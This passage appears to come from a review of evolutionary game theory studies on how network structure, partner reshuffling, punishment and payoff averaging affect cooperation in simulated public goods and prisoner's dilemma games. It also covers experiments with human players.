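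Shimao and Nakamaru (2013), in *Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, ran the same public goods model on a lattice and under random matching. The model had 2,500 agents, who could contribute from zero to one unit and could punish groupmates who contributed too little. Each agent played in four groups of four, made up of itself and its eight nearest neighbours. Random matching replaced those neighbours with eight agents from anywhere in the population for a single turn, so the layout of the groups stayed the same.

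Agents with low payoffs were more likely to die, and the offspring of one of the eight others then filled the empty place. Punishers can benefit from this rule, because lowering another agent's payoff may open up a place for their own offspring. At the start, no agents contributed or punished, and the simulations ran for a million generations.

Without punishment, the lattice made little difference. At r = 3, the average contribution was 0.06 on the lattice and 0.04 under random matching. Both kinds of population contributed much more once punishment could evolve, but the best form of punishment differed:

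- On the lattice, strict punishment worked better. Agents punished anyone below a threshold severely and anyone above it hardly at all.
- Under random matching, graduated punishment worked better. It became gradually milder as the contribution rose.

When Shimao and Nakamaru replaced neighbours with random agents some of the time, more randomness reduced contributions under strict punishment and increased them under graduated punishment. Random matching can therefore raise or lower contributions depending on another feature of the model, such as the type of punishment, even when the game and the update rule stay the same.

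### Agents who change their interaction groups

A population in which only some agents change partners falls between a fixed network and full reshuffling. Miszczak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices*, simulated this with "roaming" agents, who pick a new interaction group with probability one half after each round, while the other agents keep the group they received at the start. Agents choose partners from their nearest neighbours in the local version and from the whole population in the global version.

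Without roaming agents, cooperators dominated in the local version once r exceeded about 3.5 when agents chose among four neighbours, or 4.75 when they chose among eight. A limited share of roaming agents lowered the r needed for cooperation, while a large share raised it again. In the global version with groups of varying size, roaming agents helped cooperation when they made up roughly 10% to 50% of the population. The best share was about the same on lattices with 16, 32 and 64 agents per side.

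The result suggests that a little reshuffling can help, but the benefit depends on how agents update. When they updated one at a time instead of all together, the benefit was smaller, and with eight neighbours it almost vanished. Perc and colleagues warn that simultaneous updating can produce spurious results. They also recommend much larger lattices and longer runs than Miszczak's, which used at most 64 agents per side and about 2,000 steps. Whether a few roaming agents help in larger and longer simulations remains to be tested.

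### Playing one neighbour instead of all of them

The number of partners has no effect on the outcome in a very large, fully mixed population where agents average their payoffs, but it can matter a great deal on a network. In *Games on graphs*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2013) compared agents who average their payoffs over all their neighbours with agents who play one randomly chosen neighbour per round. They simulated 2,601 agents on two lattices and two irregular networks, with five imitation rules and either 20% or 80% cooperators at the start.

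Playing one neighbour usually led to more cooperation and made the results depend less on the imitation rule and the starting mix. On a lattice where agents copied the best performer they could see, the difference was especially clear in games with R = 1, P = 0, S below 0 and T below 1, which are mostly stag hunts.

A small group of stag hunters shows why. If a stag hunter has one other stag hunter among its four neighbours and plays all four, it averages at most 0.25 and may earn less than the hare hunters. If it plays one random neighbour, it has a one-in-four chance of earning 1. No hare hunter can earn that much when T is below 1, so every neighbour who sees the payoff switches to hunting stag. Lucky meetings also spread the efficient convention in the model of Robson and Vega-Redondo, but here the new stag hunters stay next to each other.

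In *Stochastic interactions increase cooperation in a spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bausch (2015) found more cooperation when agents met a random selection of their neighbours than when their partners were fixed, even with the total number of interactions held constant. This suggests that the randomness itself matters, and not only the number of games per round, at least in that model.

When agents play every neighbour, those with more neighbours also play more games. On a lattice, adding up payoffs instead of averaging them only strengthens selection. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures* (Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert, 2014) shows that the choice between adding and averaging can be decisive when some agents have many more neighbours than others.

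The simplest case is a star, in which one central agent plays with many outer agents who play only with it. Suppose there are ten outer agents, and cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c = 1 and raises its partner's by b = 3. If the central agent averages its payoffs over its ten games, an outer cooperator still loses 1 but raises the central agent's payoff by only 0.3. With averaged payoffs, a large star cannot support cooperation under weak selection. Networks with a few highly connected agents also support more cooperation when agents add up their payoffs, and averaging can remove this advantage.

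Maciejewski and colleagues also let agents meet random neighbours one at a time and add up their payoffs until they copied someone, which reset their totals. When games were frequent relative to imitation, lattices and highly unequal networks supported nearly the same amount of cooperation. Payoffs became unequal on the lattice even though every agent had the same number of neighbours, because some agents happened to play more games and accumulated higher payoffs. Those agents were then less likely to copy others and lose their totals, so they could accumulate still more.

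### Experiments with people

Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing their condition by having people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on a given network, and expected more cooperation when each player had fewer neighbours. Several experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite gave little support to the broader idea that networks promote cooperation. Cassar found that cooperation was difficult to reach on local, random and small-world networks. Grujić and colleagues found that a lattice did not promote cooperation in most cases, and Kirchkamp and Nagel obtained similar results. In a later experiment, networks with large differences in the number of neighbours did not increase cooperation either.

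One likely reason is that people switch strategies too often for clusters to last. In the experiment that measured exploration rates, players often switched even when all four neighbours shared their strategy. When a player in a cluster of cooperators does this, the cluster then contains a defector.

The pair approximation gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose that agents on a large random network have four neighbours and use death-birth updating, except that a share of updates are random choices between the two strategies:

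| Share of updates that are random | Extra cooperating neighbours of a cooperator | b/c needed for selection to favour cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 1 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 4.8 |
| 35% | 0.53 | 7.5 |

The last row uses the rate of random switching that would alone explain 20% cooperation in public goods experiments. At that rate the network still gives cooperators some advantage, but they need nearly twice the benefit to profit from it.

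People may also respond to what their neighbours do rather than to what they earn. In the standard network game, a player makes one choice for all its neighbours, so a player who stops cooperating because of one defector also withdraws help from cooperative neighbours, who may then do the same to their own neighbours. A player who can choose partners can instead leave the defector and keep the others.

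Such responses complicate the comparison between fixed and reshuffled networks. Reshuffling changes only whether clusters can form in the models, but with human players it also removes the chance to reciprocate, so higher cooperation on a fixed network would not by itself show that people copy successful neighbours. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing some players their neighbours' choices and payoffs and others only the choices, without telling them how choices determine payoffs. If players who saw only choices cooperated just as much on the fixed network, copying high earners could not be the main cause.
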